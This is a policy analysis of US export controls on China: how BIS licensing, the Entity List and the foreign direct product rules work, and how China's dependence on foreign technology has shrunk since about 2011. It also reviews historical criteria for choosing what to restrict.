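# Choosing what to restrict: export controls on China when fewer leverage points remain

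## What is an export control, and when does it give one country leverage over another?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending goods, software or technical know-how abroad without a government licence. Governments use these rules to keep weapons, and the goods used to make them, away from adversaries. In the United States, the State Department controls exports of weapons themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

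Controls on chip technology for China hardly existed a decade ago. By 2025, as Steinfeld wrote in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, they covered nearly everything at the advanced end of the industry. A seller always loses something by refusing a sale. How much the buyer loses depends on how badly it needed the item and whether another supplier, foreign or domestic, can provide it.

### From the list to the licence

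The American rules for dual-use goods are the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, applies them to everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some goods made abroad. Whether an exporter needs a licence for an item covered by the regulations depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

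The exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical parameters and gives each entry a number and one or more reasons for control. Entry 6A007, for instance, covers gravity meters, which BIS controls for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then checks a chart with a row for each country and a column for each reason. An X where the two meet means that the shipment needs a licence. Licence exceptions let some shipments go without an application, but according to BIS they generally do not apply when the restriction is based on the buyer, the use or an embargo.

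If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application under its published policy for that kind of case. The policy may be case-by-case review or a "presumption of denial", under which officials start out expecting to refuse. BIS also hears appeals against its own refusals, and Steinfeld notes that American judges rarely interfere in matters of national security.

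The time it takes to get a licence decision can matter as much as the decision itself, because a six-month wait makes a licence requirement close to a temporary ban. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports results from a CSIS survey in March 2026. Of the semiconductor and information technology companies that answered, 56 per cent put their average review time above 180 days, and 54 per cent had lost business because of delays. These companies have an interest in faster licensing, so their answers may overstate the problem.

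### Four ways to draw a control

Officials can draw a control around an item, a buyer, a use or a country, and in practice they mix the four.

A control on an item needs a technical threshold to define what is restricted. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 500 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,000. BIS defends this level of detail by arguing that vaguer criteria would leave exporters dependent on officials' interpretations. But manufacturers can also use a published threshold to see exactly how good a product they may still sell. An item control that applies to every buyer in a country is a countrywide control.

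BIS controls exports to named buyers through the Entity List. Exports to a listed organisation need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS can add a name without first asking for public comment. It listed Huawei, the telecoms company, in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020. SMIC's restrictions also varied by item. BIS applied a presumption of denial to equipment uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, but was more lenient about equipment for older production lines. A listed company can easily change its name, or it can buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS tried to stop purchases through subsidiaries by extending the restrictions to firms at least half-owned by listed companies. It suspended this rule that November, during a trade truce with Beijing, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*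 (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. The rule that BIS issued in October 2022, the first to aim at China's advanced chip sector as a whole, requires a licence for listed chips that the seller knows will go into a Chinese supercomputer. It also requires American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips, even if no American goods are involved. End-use controls can cover buyers who are not on any list, but they depend on the seller knowing the intended use, which a buyer trying to evade them will not disclose.

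Country controls range from the X on the chart to a full embargo, as with Cuba, where nearly every export needs a licence. They can also apply to countries that are not the target. The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk that the chips will be sent on to other countries.

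That rule combines all four methods. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers advanced AI chips (an item) for data centres that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power over the network (a use). It applies when the customers are headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, so it defines buyers by a shared feature rather than by name. It also restricts by geography, through the five added countries, but excludes American-headquartered companies there.

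### How US law reaches goods made abroad

Washington claims authority over foreign-made goods on two grounds: what they contain and how their makers produced them.

The first ground has a minimum threshold, called the de minimis rule. A foreign product bound for China comes under US rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. For a few destinations, including Iran and Cuba, the threshold is 10 per cent. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, the calculation counts only American parts that would themselves need a licence. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2008) that the threshold is meant to limit US jurisdiction over foreign products with only a little sensitive American content. BIS has removed the threshold for some goods. For example, certain advanced chipmaking tools bound for China come under US rules if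 they contain even one controlled American chip, unless an exemption applies.

The second ground is the foreign direct product rule. It covers foreign goods that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, and goods from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Suppose a chip factory outside the United States makes a silicon wafer with no American parts. The content test does not cover the wafer. But suppose the factory used a machine built on controlled American technology, even just to test the wafer, and knows that Huawei is a party to the purchase of the finished chip. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, the wafer then needs a US licence before it can go to the company that will finish the chip. This requirement applies even if no American company is involved in the deal.

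Steinfeld counted eight versions of the direct product rule in 2025, most of them written after 2018, each for particular goods, buyers or countries. A foreign manufacturer can get under the de minimis level by swapping American components for others, a practice known as design-out, but may have to re-equip a factory to escape the direct product rule.

*The United States Announces Export Controls*, a 2023 note in the *American Journal of International Law*, pointed out that Dutch and Japanese companies could make the October 2022 U.S. rule ineffective by building chipmaking equipment without American technology and selling it to China. The United States therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to pass their own controls. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asserted authority over lithography machines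 (the tools that print circuit patterns on silicon) from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands adopted comparable rules.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Cold War version of this cooperation was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which ran from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technology that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. CoCom was an informal "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty because some governments preferred not to advertise it. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996 and is much looser. Its 42 participants, including Russia, keep a common list and exchange information, but the arrangement names no target country and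 each government decides for itself what to license. CSIS reports that new controls take three years on average. Russia can block any proposal by itself, so in 2024 the United States and some partners began adopting controls as a group without it, under the nickname "Wassenaar Minus One".

### Three conditions of leverage

A leverage point, which many writers call a chokepoint, is something that China needs, that the United States and its allies can withhold, and that China cannot soon replace. Political scientists who study "weaponized interdependence", notably Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, have argued that controlling such points gives Washington great coercive power. But all three conditions must hold at once, and an episode from CoCom's last years shows what happens when they don't.

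In 1987 US intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had propellers more advanced, and much quieter, than any Soviet industry had made before. Machining them took advanced milling equipment that CoCom's members had agreed not to sell, but Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold it anyway. The Soviet navy needed the equipment and Soviet industry was behind, but these sales broke the second condition, so the control failed. It would also have failed without either of the other two conditions. Soviet engineers could have ignored the embargo if they had known another way to quieten a submarine. The embargo would have delayed them by only a year if Soviet toolmakers had been that close to building a good enough machine.

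The October 2022 rule looked strong by this test when BIS wrote it. China wanted high-end chips and made no equivalents, and every such chip had some American connection. It was less clear that the United States could withhold supply on its own, because Dutch and Japanese companies also made chipmaking tools.

Each condition is a matter of degree. How much a country needs a technology depends on what it wants to do with it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that a country can stay well short of the technical frontier and still build military capabilities good enough to compete. Withholding is also incomplete, because buyers get around controls through smuggling, stockpiles and resale from third countries. How much that matters depends on what they can do with the goods. The Soviet Union obtained a good deal of Western technology but was poor at spreading it through its economy, whereas Chinese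 firms have absorbed what they get and built on it.

The best-known Cold War estimate gives a rough idea of how long replacement takes. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control effort, judged that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was assessing his own department's work, and the CIA disclosed soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Even if he was right, controls that most Western suppliers observed delayed the Soviets by five years at most.

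### What a control is for

Whether a few years is a success depends on the aim. Governments restrict exports for at least four reasons, and an item that suits one may be a poor choice for another.

The oldest aim of export controls is to deny another country a military capability. A single illicit sale can defeat that aim, as the sale of the milling machines did. The best goods to restrict are closely tied to a weapon and have few sellers and few civilian buyers, so officials can watch each shipment and legitimate trade loses little.

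Delaying a rival is a broader aim. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, dropped the older goal of staying a couple of generations ahead and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Some leakage is tolerable because the point is to slow an industry, or, as the historian Chris Miller puts it, to throw "sand in the gears". A government with this aim has more reason to restrict the means of production than finished goods. American officials took that view of the Soviet Union in the 1970s, when they shifted their attention from products to "design and manufacturing know-how". The drawback is that these controls are broad, because civilian and military factories use the same know-how.

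A government can also use an export control to punish a company. BIS put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE on the Entity List in 2016 for re-exporting goods to Iran in breach of US sanctions. ZTE agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million, and came off the list in 2017. Punishment of this kind can work even if the goods have no strategic importance, as long as the company cannot manage without them and can get the control lifted by changing its behaviour. The US gave a similar reason for listing Huawei in 2019, but according to Steinfeld the policy soon shifted to holding back Chinese technology in general, and a company cannot end that kind of control by behaving well.

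Finally, a government may restrict an export so that it can offer to lift the restriction in a negotiation. In 2025, after China had cut off exports of rare earths, the Trump administration restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane. Ethane is a raw material for plastics with no obvious bearing on national security, but that hardly matters when a control is meant for bargaining. The restriction needs to hurt the buyer quickly, and the seller must be able to resume supply without regret. In June the administration lifted the new restrictions and allowed licensed sales of the H20, an Nvidia AI chip, and China agreed to license rare earth exports again.

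The last two aims require a control that can be lifted, which conflicts with denial and delay. CSIS objects that once Washington has traded away a restriction it had called vital to security, allies have reason to doubt the next one. Lifting the ban on chip-design software after a few weeks did secure a Chinese commitment on rare earths, though tensions flared again within three months. The exchange also used up some of the leverage, because Beijing had moved funding to Chinese makers of the software when the ban began and still considered it urgent to replace the American product after the ban ended.

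## What could be withheld from China around 2011, and what can be withheld now?

Around 2011 China could not make much of what an advanced manufacturing economy needs. It imported most of its chips, its airliners and their engines, its better hospital scanners and machine tools, and its engineering design software. Most of this came from the United States, Japan and Europe, which could in principle have refused to sell it. China now makes much of this itself and exports some. It still depends on other countries mainly for advanced chips and the machines that make them, jet engines, scientific instruments, high-end machine tools and engineering software.

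Nobody seriously disputes that fewer things can be withheld from China now than around 2011. But the popular figures for how far China has come are weak, and a shorter list of dependencies does not by itself mean less leverage.

### What China imported around 2011

Figures for 2011 are patchy, so most of those used here come from a few years before or after. Several of the best are in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, which the research firm Rhodium Group wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce. In 2010 Chinese companies had 10 per cent of their home market for colour Doppler ultrasound scanners. Chinese hospitals still relied mostly on GE HealthCare, Siemens and Philips for MRI and CT machines in the mid-2010s. Chinese chip companies earned 1.9 per cent of world semiconductor revenue in 2013. China was the world's second-largest aviation market but had no large airliner of its own.

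China's factories and laboratories also relied on foreign technology. The country ran a trade deficit in machine tools until the late 2010s. The best lithography machine Chinese engineers developed under the 2011–2015 five-year plan printed 90-nanometre features, about the level of a desktop processor from 2004. The Tianhe-1A, which in November 2010 became the first Chinese computer to top the ranking of the world's fastest, ran on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips.

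But even then, China did not depend equally on foreign suppliers for everything. By Rhodium's figures, China made 40 per cent of the world's solar cells in 2008, and by 2009 domestic manufacturers had about 85 per cent of the Chinese market for high-speed trains. Foreign companies had helped them win that share. Between 2004 and 2006 Beijing invited Kawasaki, Bombardier, Alstom and Siemens to bid for train orders on condition that they worked with Chinese manufacturers and shared technology, and they accepted. Chinese companies' share of the domestic market for cardiovascular stents rose even faster, from 5 per cent in 2004 to 79 per cent in 2008. Foreign sellers have very little leverage over a good that China can replace in four years, even if China seems completely dependent on them at the start.

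In 2015, when the Chinese government launched Made in China 2025, its ten-year plan for advanced manufacturing, it still described the country's core technologies and high-end equipment as "highly dependent on foreign countries". The plan did not list the technologies and equipment concerned, and the best source for such a list is a newspaper.

### The 35 technologies of 2018

In April 2018 Washington banned American companies from supplying ZTE, which had broken the terms of its settlement over exports to Iran. Days later *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, began a series on technologies that foreigners could cut off, and it had published 35 articles by July. According to The Register's *Revealed the semi secret list of techs Beijing really really wishes it*, the reporters drew on Chinese academics, industry insiders and other experts. *Decoding China’s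 Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024) calls the result the "most complete and concrete list" of China's bottlenecks. But the list was a work of journalism, and the newspaper published no rule for choosing its subjects.

China's education ministry later posted a summary, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021). The entries range from whole industries to obscure parts:

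- Velodyne, an American company, had more than 80 per cent of the market for lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars see.
- China imported at least 90 per cent of its high-pressure piston pumps, which drive heavy hydraulic machinery.
- Chinese tunnel-boring machines were close to the world's best, but their makers bought the main bearings from Germany and Sweden.
- Canon Tokki of Japan dominated the high-end machines for making OLED screens and built perhaps a dozen a year, so Chinese firms could not always get one at any price.
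- No Chinese company made transmission electron microscopes. Domestic makers had 5 to 10 per cent of the market for the simpler scanning type.

Many of the items came close to meeting the conditions for leverage. In its analysis of the series, CSET concluded that one or a few companies in the United States or other like-minded democracies dominated the supply of the items China depended on most.

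Other entries fit badly. Airworthiness standards are on the list because approval from American and European regulators opens foreign markets to an aircraft engine. This gives the regulators real power over China's aviation industry, but that power doesn't depend on export licences. The list also includes a laboratory method for finding where proteins bind to RNA, even though researchers elsewhere were describing it in published papers. Every entry counts equally, so a milling cutter for maintaining railway track has the same weight as lithography.

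Some of the dependence was also by choice. CSET found that Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Chinese database software existed in 2018, for example, but banks and telecoms companies would not consider it. Banning the foreign product would have been expensive for such buyers, but it would have hurt much less than banning something with no Chinese version. It would also have given the domestic supplier customers it could not win by itself.

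### How many of the 35 has China replaced?

*China's 35 Critical Technologies*, a blog post from about 2023 by the hardware vendor DiskMFR, gives an early count of at least 21 technologies that China had "overcome". Its standard of proof was low. For robot touch sensors, it cites research at two universities. For engine nacelles, the housings around aircraft engines, it cites a nacelle for a foreign engine, the LEAP-1A, that arrived in Tianjin for assembly in China.

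*China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (Zhang, 2025), published in the newsletter Baiguan in May 2025, is a translation of an unnamed Chinese article. The article also gives a figure of "over 21 areas" for domestic substitution, so the number may have been circulating for a while. It lists lidar, heavy gas turbines, landing-gear steel, OLED equipment and touch sensors as successes, and lithography, chipmaking, operating systems and industrial software as areas of partial progress. The technologies it lists as still dominated by foreigners include extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which the most advanced chips require, and electron microscopes and other high-end scientific instruments, more than 90 per cent of which China imports.

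The arithmetic is unreliable. Zhang's introduction says China has broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70 per cent of the areas, but the translated article applies that percentage to technologies with "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress", a far weaker achievement. The article names only ten of the supposed 21 or more successes and gives no individual verdict on 17 of the original 35 items. It does include aircraft engines, although the 2018 series covered only their housings.

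CGTN's *The Art of Governance* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, credits the country with "fundamental breakthroughs" in 32 of the 35 areas, eleven more than a year earlier. CGTN's summary does not identify the remaining three areas or explain what counts as a breakthrough. Such rapid progress would be extraordinary, so a looser definition is the more likely explanation.

Some individual items can be checked against an assessment by a Chinese Academy of Engineering panel, *中国制造业十大重点领域突破发展成效评估* (王, 尤 and colleagues, 2026). For it, 26 academicians and more than 500 industry specialists assessed the results of Made in China 2025 up to the end of 2024. The panel confirms that Chinese industry now uses domestic high-end bearing steel, one of Zhang's successes, but is more cautious about gas turbines. A Chinese company had run a 50-megawatt machine at full load in 2020, but the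 300-megawatt model, the size that competes with the big foreign makers in power stations, was still in trials. Zhang's article lists gas turbines under "full or near-complete substitution", which is at best premature.

Judging by the tallies, China has replaced a substantial share of the 35, perhaps around half, and has a working prototype or a cheaper, lower-grade version of many others. The tallies don't support a more exact estimate.

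### Scorecards for Made in China 2025

The evaluations of Made in China 2025 rest on better data, though they measure different things. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) compares results with Chinese planners' targets. The Commission, which advises Congress, judged that China broadly reached its goals in half of the technology sectors: electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and medicines and medical devices. It found that China fell short in chips, machine tools, robots, farm machinery and aviation, and that there was too little evidence to judge new materials.

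China sometimes missed its targets by a wide margin. Planners wanted domestic suppliers to meet half of the country's demand for chips by 2020, but those suppliers met only 16.6 per cent. For computer-controlled machine tools, the target was 80 per cent by 2025, and the actual share was about a third. The Commission adds that some of the targets were never realistic, so a missed target is weak evidence that an industry is standing still. For example, Chinese companies' share of the world's capacity for older kinds of logic chip rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023.

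According to the Commission, China did worst in markets where a few strong incumbents controlled specialised know-how and newcomers had to invest heavily before selling anything. Sellers can also withhold supply most easily in these markets, because there are few companies to coordinate and a replacement takes years.

Rhodium instead used customs statistics, which sort goods into thousands of product codes, and counted China as dependent in a code when it imported twice as much as it exported. China was dependent in 30 per cent of advanced electronics codes in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2023. Dependence almost disappeared in rail and power generation. Imports of rail bogies, the wheeled frames under train carriages, fell from $70 million to $1.4 million. The share of dependent codes barely changed in aerospace (41 to 40 per cent) or in biotechnology and medical devices (39 to 38 per cent).

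That last number seems to conflict with the Commission's favourable grade for medicines and medical devices. 王 and colleagues also place both industries behind the world's best, even though Chinese companies raised their share of the domestic market for high-end devices from under 10 per cent to 40 per cent in a decade. All three findings can be right, because China can meet its planners' goals while still importing the most sophisticated products and trailing the leading foreign companies. The import figure is the most useful of the three for choosing export controls, but it omits something important.

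Rhodium found that China cut imports partly by getting foreign companies to manufacture inside the country. Foreign firms had about 80 per cent of the Chinese market for CT scanners in 2022, while imports met only about 40 per cent of demand. South Korean companies own roughly 62 per cent of China's memory-chip production. An export ban on finished scanners or memory chips would not affect those made in these factories. The companies' home governments could still restrict the equipment, parts and expertise that the factories need, so some leverage remains.

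China's dependence on foreign suppliers has deepened in other areas. Its imports of chipmaking equipment have more than tripled since 2015, and its imports of electron microscopes have almost quadrupled. An economy that moves into more advanced work needs more advanced tools, and it may have to buy them abroad for a time.

### From buyer to seller

Lidar shows how fast a position can reverse. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily* reported that Chinese products had "almost no influence" in the field. By 2025 two Chinese companies, Hesai and RoboSense, were competing worldwide, and Velodyne was no longer a separate company after a 2023 merger. Velodyne's 80 per cent share had been of a young market, which then grew around Chinese carmakers. Electric and hybrid vehicles rose from 3 per cent of Chinese car sales in 2015 to 40 per cent in August 2024, which gave Chinese sensor makers customers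 in their own country. Rhodium found that Chinese firms advanced furthest in industries that needed a lot of capital, had large domestic demand, or had no established global leader. Lidar met at least two of these conditions.

China's position has changed even more in batteries. The 2018 series included battery separators, the thin films that keep a cell's electrodes apart, because China depended heavily on imports of the better grades. In *第15次5カ年計画を控えた中国の産業・科学技術の現状と課題* (2026), a study of Chinese industry from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, the economist Shingo Ito lists battery cells among the things the United States depends on China for, along with rare earths, solar power and the raw materials for medicines. Ito lists advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, jet engines, and ethane and related chemicals among the things China depends on the United States for.

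Beijing has begun to think about what it could withhold. The Star reported in June that Chinese researchers have drafted their own list of technologies to restrict, covering 63 sectors (*China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies on 63 tech*, 2026).

The most capable machine tools are still a leverage point, though machine tools as a category stopped being one years ago. China's trade balance in machine tools turned positive in 2019, with a surplus of $420 million, and the surplus has grown since. China has also become a supplier to countries under Western sanctions. Between January 2023 and July 2024, it provided 62 per cent of Russia's imports of computer-controlled machine tools, according to a Ukrainian research body whose count includes the Chinese subsidiaries of European firms. But China still runs a deficit in the most capable machines, and foreign companies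 control 90 per cent of its market for high-end ball screws, the parts that position a cutting tool precisely.

The same split between ordinary and top grades runs through most of the items with usable figures:

| Item | Earlier position | Latest position | Leverage left | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | US firm Velodyne had over 80% of the market (2018) | Chinese firms compete worldwide (2025) | Little | CSET; Zhang |
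| Carbon fibre | Chinese makers had 12.5% of their home market (2015) | Over 60% (2023) | Some, in the top grades | The Commission |
| Industrial robots | Chinese makers had 18% of their home market (2015) | 52% (2024) | Some, mainly in precision parts | The Commission |
| Heavy gas turbines | Almost all imported (2018) | 300-megawatt model in trials (2024) | Some, for large models | CSET; 王 and colleagues |
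| Memory chips | Foreign firms met all demand (2015) | Chinese firms met 10–15% (2022) | Yes, but shrinking | Rhodium Group |
| High-end machine tools | Chinese makers had 8% of their home market (2018) | About 15% | Yes | The Commission; Rhodium Group |
| Engineering software | Foreign products dominated (2018) | Foreign firms had over 90% of the market for R&D software (about 2021) | Yes | CSET; Rhodium Group |
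| Airliner engines | No Chinese engine in service (2015) | The CJ-1000A still in trials (2025) | Yes | The Commission |
| Electron microscopes | No Chinese transmission type (2018) | Over 90% of high-end instruments imported (2025) | Yes | CSET; Zhang |
| Lithography | Best Chinese machine at 90 nanometres (2011–15) | No EUV machine (2025) | Yes | CSET; Zhang |

Even these figures vary by source. Rhodium, for instance, puts the Chinese share of the robot market in 2015 at 29 per cent rather than 18, and 王 and colleagues put the 2024 share at nearly 60 per cent rather than 52.

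### Why a breakthrough is not a replacement

In 2011 China's science ministry set out to end the country's reliance on imported ballpoint-pen tips. According to The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese industry, the state-owned company Taiyuan Iron and Steel spent five years and 60 million yuan of public money on the problem before it began producing the tips. Its shares then rose by almost 30 per cent.

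Pen manufacturers were reluctant to use the new steel because it did not work well with their Swiss machines or their Japanese and German ink. Steel mills also had little reason to run a production line for so little metal. China reportedly still imports 80 per cent of its ballpoints, though a tally like CGTN's would presumably include the new steel as a breakthrough.

The difficulty with pen tips is a general one. A part has to fit the machines, materials and habits around it, and a buyer with a reliable foreign supplier has little reason to risk switching. CSET noticed a similar problem in the 2018 articles, where inventions from universities and research institutes often found no commercial use. Officials are still trying to solve it. In 2025 the industry ministry chose 67 technologies as priorities for moving into commercial use, according to CSET's *Notice of the General Office of the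 Ministry of Industry and Information*. A notice from Shanghai and three neighbouring provinces, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于开展2026年长三角区域重点产品、工艺“一条龙”应用征集的通知* (2026), calls for projects to get domestic parts and processes adopted. It describes the obstacles as products that buyers cannot use, that do not work well, or that buyers do not know how to use.

An export control can remove part of this problem for Beijing, because buyers who lose their foreign supplier have to try the domestic one. So a prototype that nobody wants today still has value as insurance. A government deciding what to restrict needs to know whether a Chinese factory already uses the domestic version in production, at what yield and cost, and how long other factories would need to switch, which a press release about a successful test doesn't show.

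Research rankings are an even poorer guide to what can be withheld. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tracks which countries publish the best research in what it calls critical technologies. In 2025, China ranked first in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States in the other eight, according to *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2026) in *Nature*. These rankings don't measure leverage, so they don't show that Washington has almost nothing left to withhold.

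But the tracker covers research papers, which are a poor guide to whether a country can make products such as jet engines this year. One of the eight American leads is in geoengineering, where there is hardly a product to withhold. Between 2015 and 2023, China's share of the most influential publications rose by an average of 18 percentage points across the fields of Made in China 2025, while its purchases of foreign electron microscopes soared. Good laboratories need good instruments, so stronger research may well have increased China's dependence on foreign ones. The rankings are of some use in predicting what a country will be able to make later, because one with many leading materials scientists has a better chance of eventually making its own turbine blades.

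### Unused leverage and higher stakes

Much of the leverage that Washington seems to have lost since 2011 was theoretical. When *Science and Technology Daily* published its series, China was still importing most of the goods it covered in large quantities. The reporters wrote about what would happen if someone stopped selling underwater connectors or fuel-cell materials. The cut-offs that had alarmed them, or soon would, targeted two companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, rather than the whole country.

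Foreign companies withheld some technology for commercial reasons. The makers of heavy gas turbines sold the machines to China but refused to hand over the designs or the technology for the components that get hottest. Aircraft manufacturers kept their most advanced production at home, partly because of export controls. But sellers generally wanted access to the Chinese market, and the high-speed train makers gave up technology to get it.

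It is hard to imagine a government restricting many of these items. If one had blocked sales of the tiny spheres that hold apart the glass in a television screen, Japanese or European suppliers would have lost their largest customers, and nobody would have been safer. The lost leverage matters more for items with plausible military uses, such as landing-gear steel, rocket-engine steel and seabed connectors. Even for these, the United States would often have needed another country's agreement, since many of the leading suppliers were not American.

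The number of leverage points fell, but some of those that remained became far more important. Rhodium points out that artificial intelligence was not one of the priorities of Made in China 2025, published in 2015. In the education ministry's summary of the 2018 series, the entry on chips covers communications, computers, memory and displays but does not mention AI. The graphics chips in the Tianhe-1A were useful for scientific simulation, and an American refusal to sell them in 2010 would have inconvenienced some physicists and weapons designers. By 2025 the Commission was describing computing power as a key ingredient of AI, and so of economic and military strength. The Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors by 2024, which suggests how much it wants to stop depending on foreign ones.

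This makes a simple count misleading in both directions. The loss of lidar, pumps and bearing steel removed several entries from the list but little leverage that Washington would ever have used. Lithography, which remains on the list, is a single entry, but the whole advanced chip industry depends on it. A better measure would weight each item by what China would lose without it and how long it would take to replace. None of the tallies attempts this, and replacement time is especially hard to estimate.

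The drawback of having so few leverage points left, however valuable, is that China can concentrate its engineers and subsidies on them too. 王 and colleagues name six industries in which China is still vulnerable to foreign restrictions: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, aircraft engines, basic software and advanced materials. They propose a national programme for all six, with a special fund and five to ten years of sustained effort.

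If the estimate of the time needed is right, today's leverage points would last until some time between 2031 and 2036. Chinese forecasts of this kind have a poor record, with some too pessimistic and others too optimistic. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily* reported that domestic medical-imaging equipment, which relied on imported components, would need at least ten to twenty years to match what foreign makers had already achieved. According to the Academy panel, within about six years Chinese companies had made major advances in CT tubes and flat-panel detectors and led in some types of scanner. Planners also expected domestic companies to supply half of China's chips by 2020, but the figure was still only about 30 per cent at the end of 2025.

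## Which criteria have been used to pick items?

The United States has never settled on one test for choosing what to restrict. Since the 1970s, officials and their advisers have proposed several, each to address a different concern. In 1976, a Pentagon panel worried about teaching the Soviet Union how to make things. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought officials had too many goods to monitor any of them properly. In 2018, Congress wanted to cover technologies too new to be on any control list, and in 2022 Jake Sullivan wanted to keep a lead in technologies that speed up work in many other fields.

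These tests pick different items. Most cover at length why an item matters but offer little help in judging how long the buyer would need to replace it.

### The Bucy Report

In the mid-1970s the Defense Science Board, a group of expert advisers to the Pentagon, set up a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Its members came from industry and government, and included Maurice Mountain, who later estimated the American lead in electronics. Its four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, all reached the same conclusion.

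The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), better known as the Bucy Report, puts "design and manufacturing know-how" above everything else a country might restrict. A buyer who gets the know-how, rather than just a product, can make more products, improve on them and use the experience elsewhere, and the seller can never take the know-how back. The task force also thought that engineers could rarely learn current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

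The task force therefore ranked 17 ways of passing on technology by how well they worked. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, followed by licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures. Selling a product without detailed operating and maintenance information ranked near the bottom, along with sales brochures and trade exhibits. The task force wanted tight control of the methods at the top and no control of those at the bottom.

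It made exceptions for products of direct military significance and for what it called "keystone" equipment. For example, a factory may have all the general-purpose machines it needs to make a strategic product but lack one specialised machine. Withholding that machine leaves the others idle. The milling machines that Toshiba and Kongsberg sold to the Soviet Union look like keystones in this sense.

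The task force also had a rule about timing. It distinguished evolutionary advances, the small improvements that come with daily practice, from revolutionary ones, which jump to a new level. If two countries are on the same evolutionary track, the one behind will catch up whatever the other does, because it learns from its own practice and from knowledge that is already spreading. A control can then delay it only for a limited time. A revolutionary advance is easier to protect because few people know how to do it. So officials should refuse an export that would be a revolutionary advance for the buyer, and could approve one that would be evolutionary. They would tell the two apart by comparing the American position with the buyer's current manufacturing practice and rate of progress. No later American test came as close to dealing with replacement time.

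The task force summarized its thinking in five questions for everyday use. Does the item have a significant military use in itself? Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability? Does the deal involve active steps to transfer technology? Is the technology in a form useful for design or manufacturing? Is the technology changing fast?

None of the task force's five questions is about other suppliers. The task force knew that the United States was no longer the only source of advanced technology, and it wanted a stronger CoCom for that reason. But an official working through its questions could still have restricted something that many other countries were selling.

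The task force's low opinion of the importance of product sales holds up only partly for advanced AI chips. A buyer learns little about how to make a chip from owning one, but can still use it to train AI models. The task force did allow for such cases. It wanted officials to judge products by their "intrinsic utility", meaning what they enable a user to do, and to give little weight to buyers' promises about how they would use them. On that basis an AI chip could qualify for control, but only because of its performance.

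Congress wrote the know-how approach into law in 1979, and the Defense Department drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List. *Defense Technologies* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the list rarely informed decisions on export controls. GAO found that by 2013 officials weren't using it for those decisions at all, although that was its original purpose, and that two sections of a companion volume on emerging technologies hadn't been updated since 1999. Bucy's task force had asked for advisory committees to revise such lists continuously. The Pentagon had a plan to keep the list current but too little money to carry it out.

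### Higher walls and three tiers

Gates had seen the opposite problem, a list too long to police. As the CIA's deputy director for intelligence from 1982, he was responsible for tracking illicit transfers of American technology, and his staff spent time on goods "you could buy at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops. In April 2010 he complained in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (Gates, 2010) that the government still reviewed tens of thousands of applications a year for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approved well over 95 per cent of them. A company with permission to export an F-16 fighter needed further licences for the aircraft's parts.

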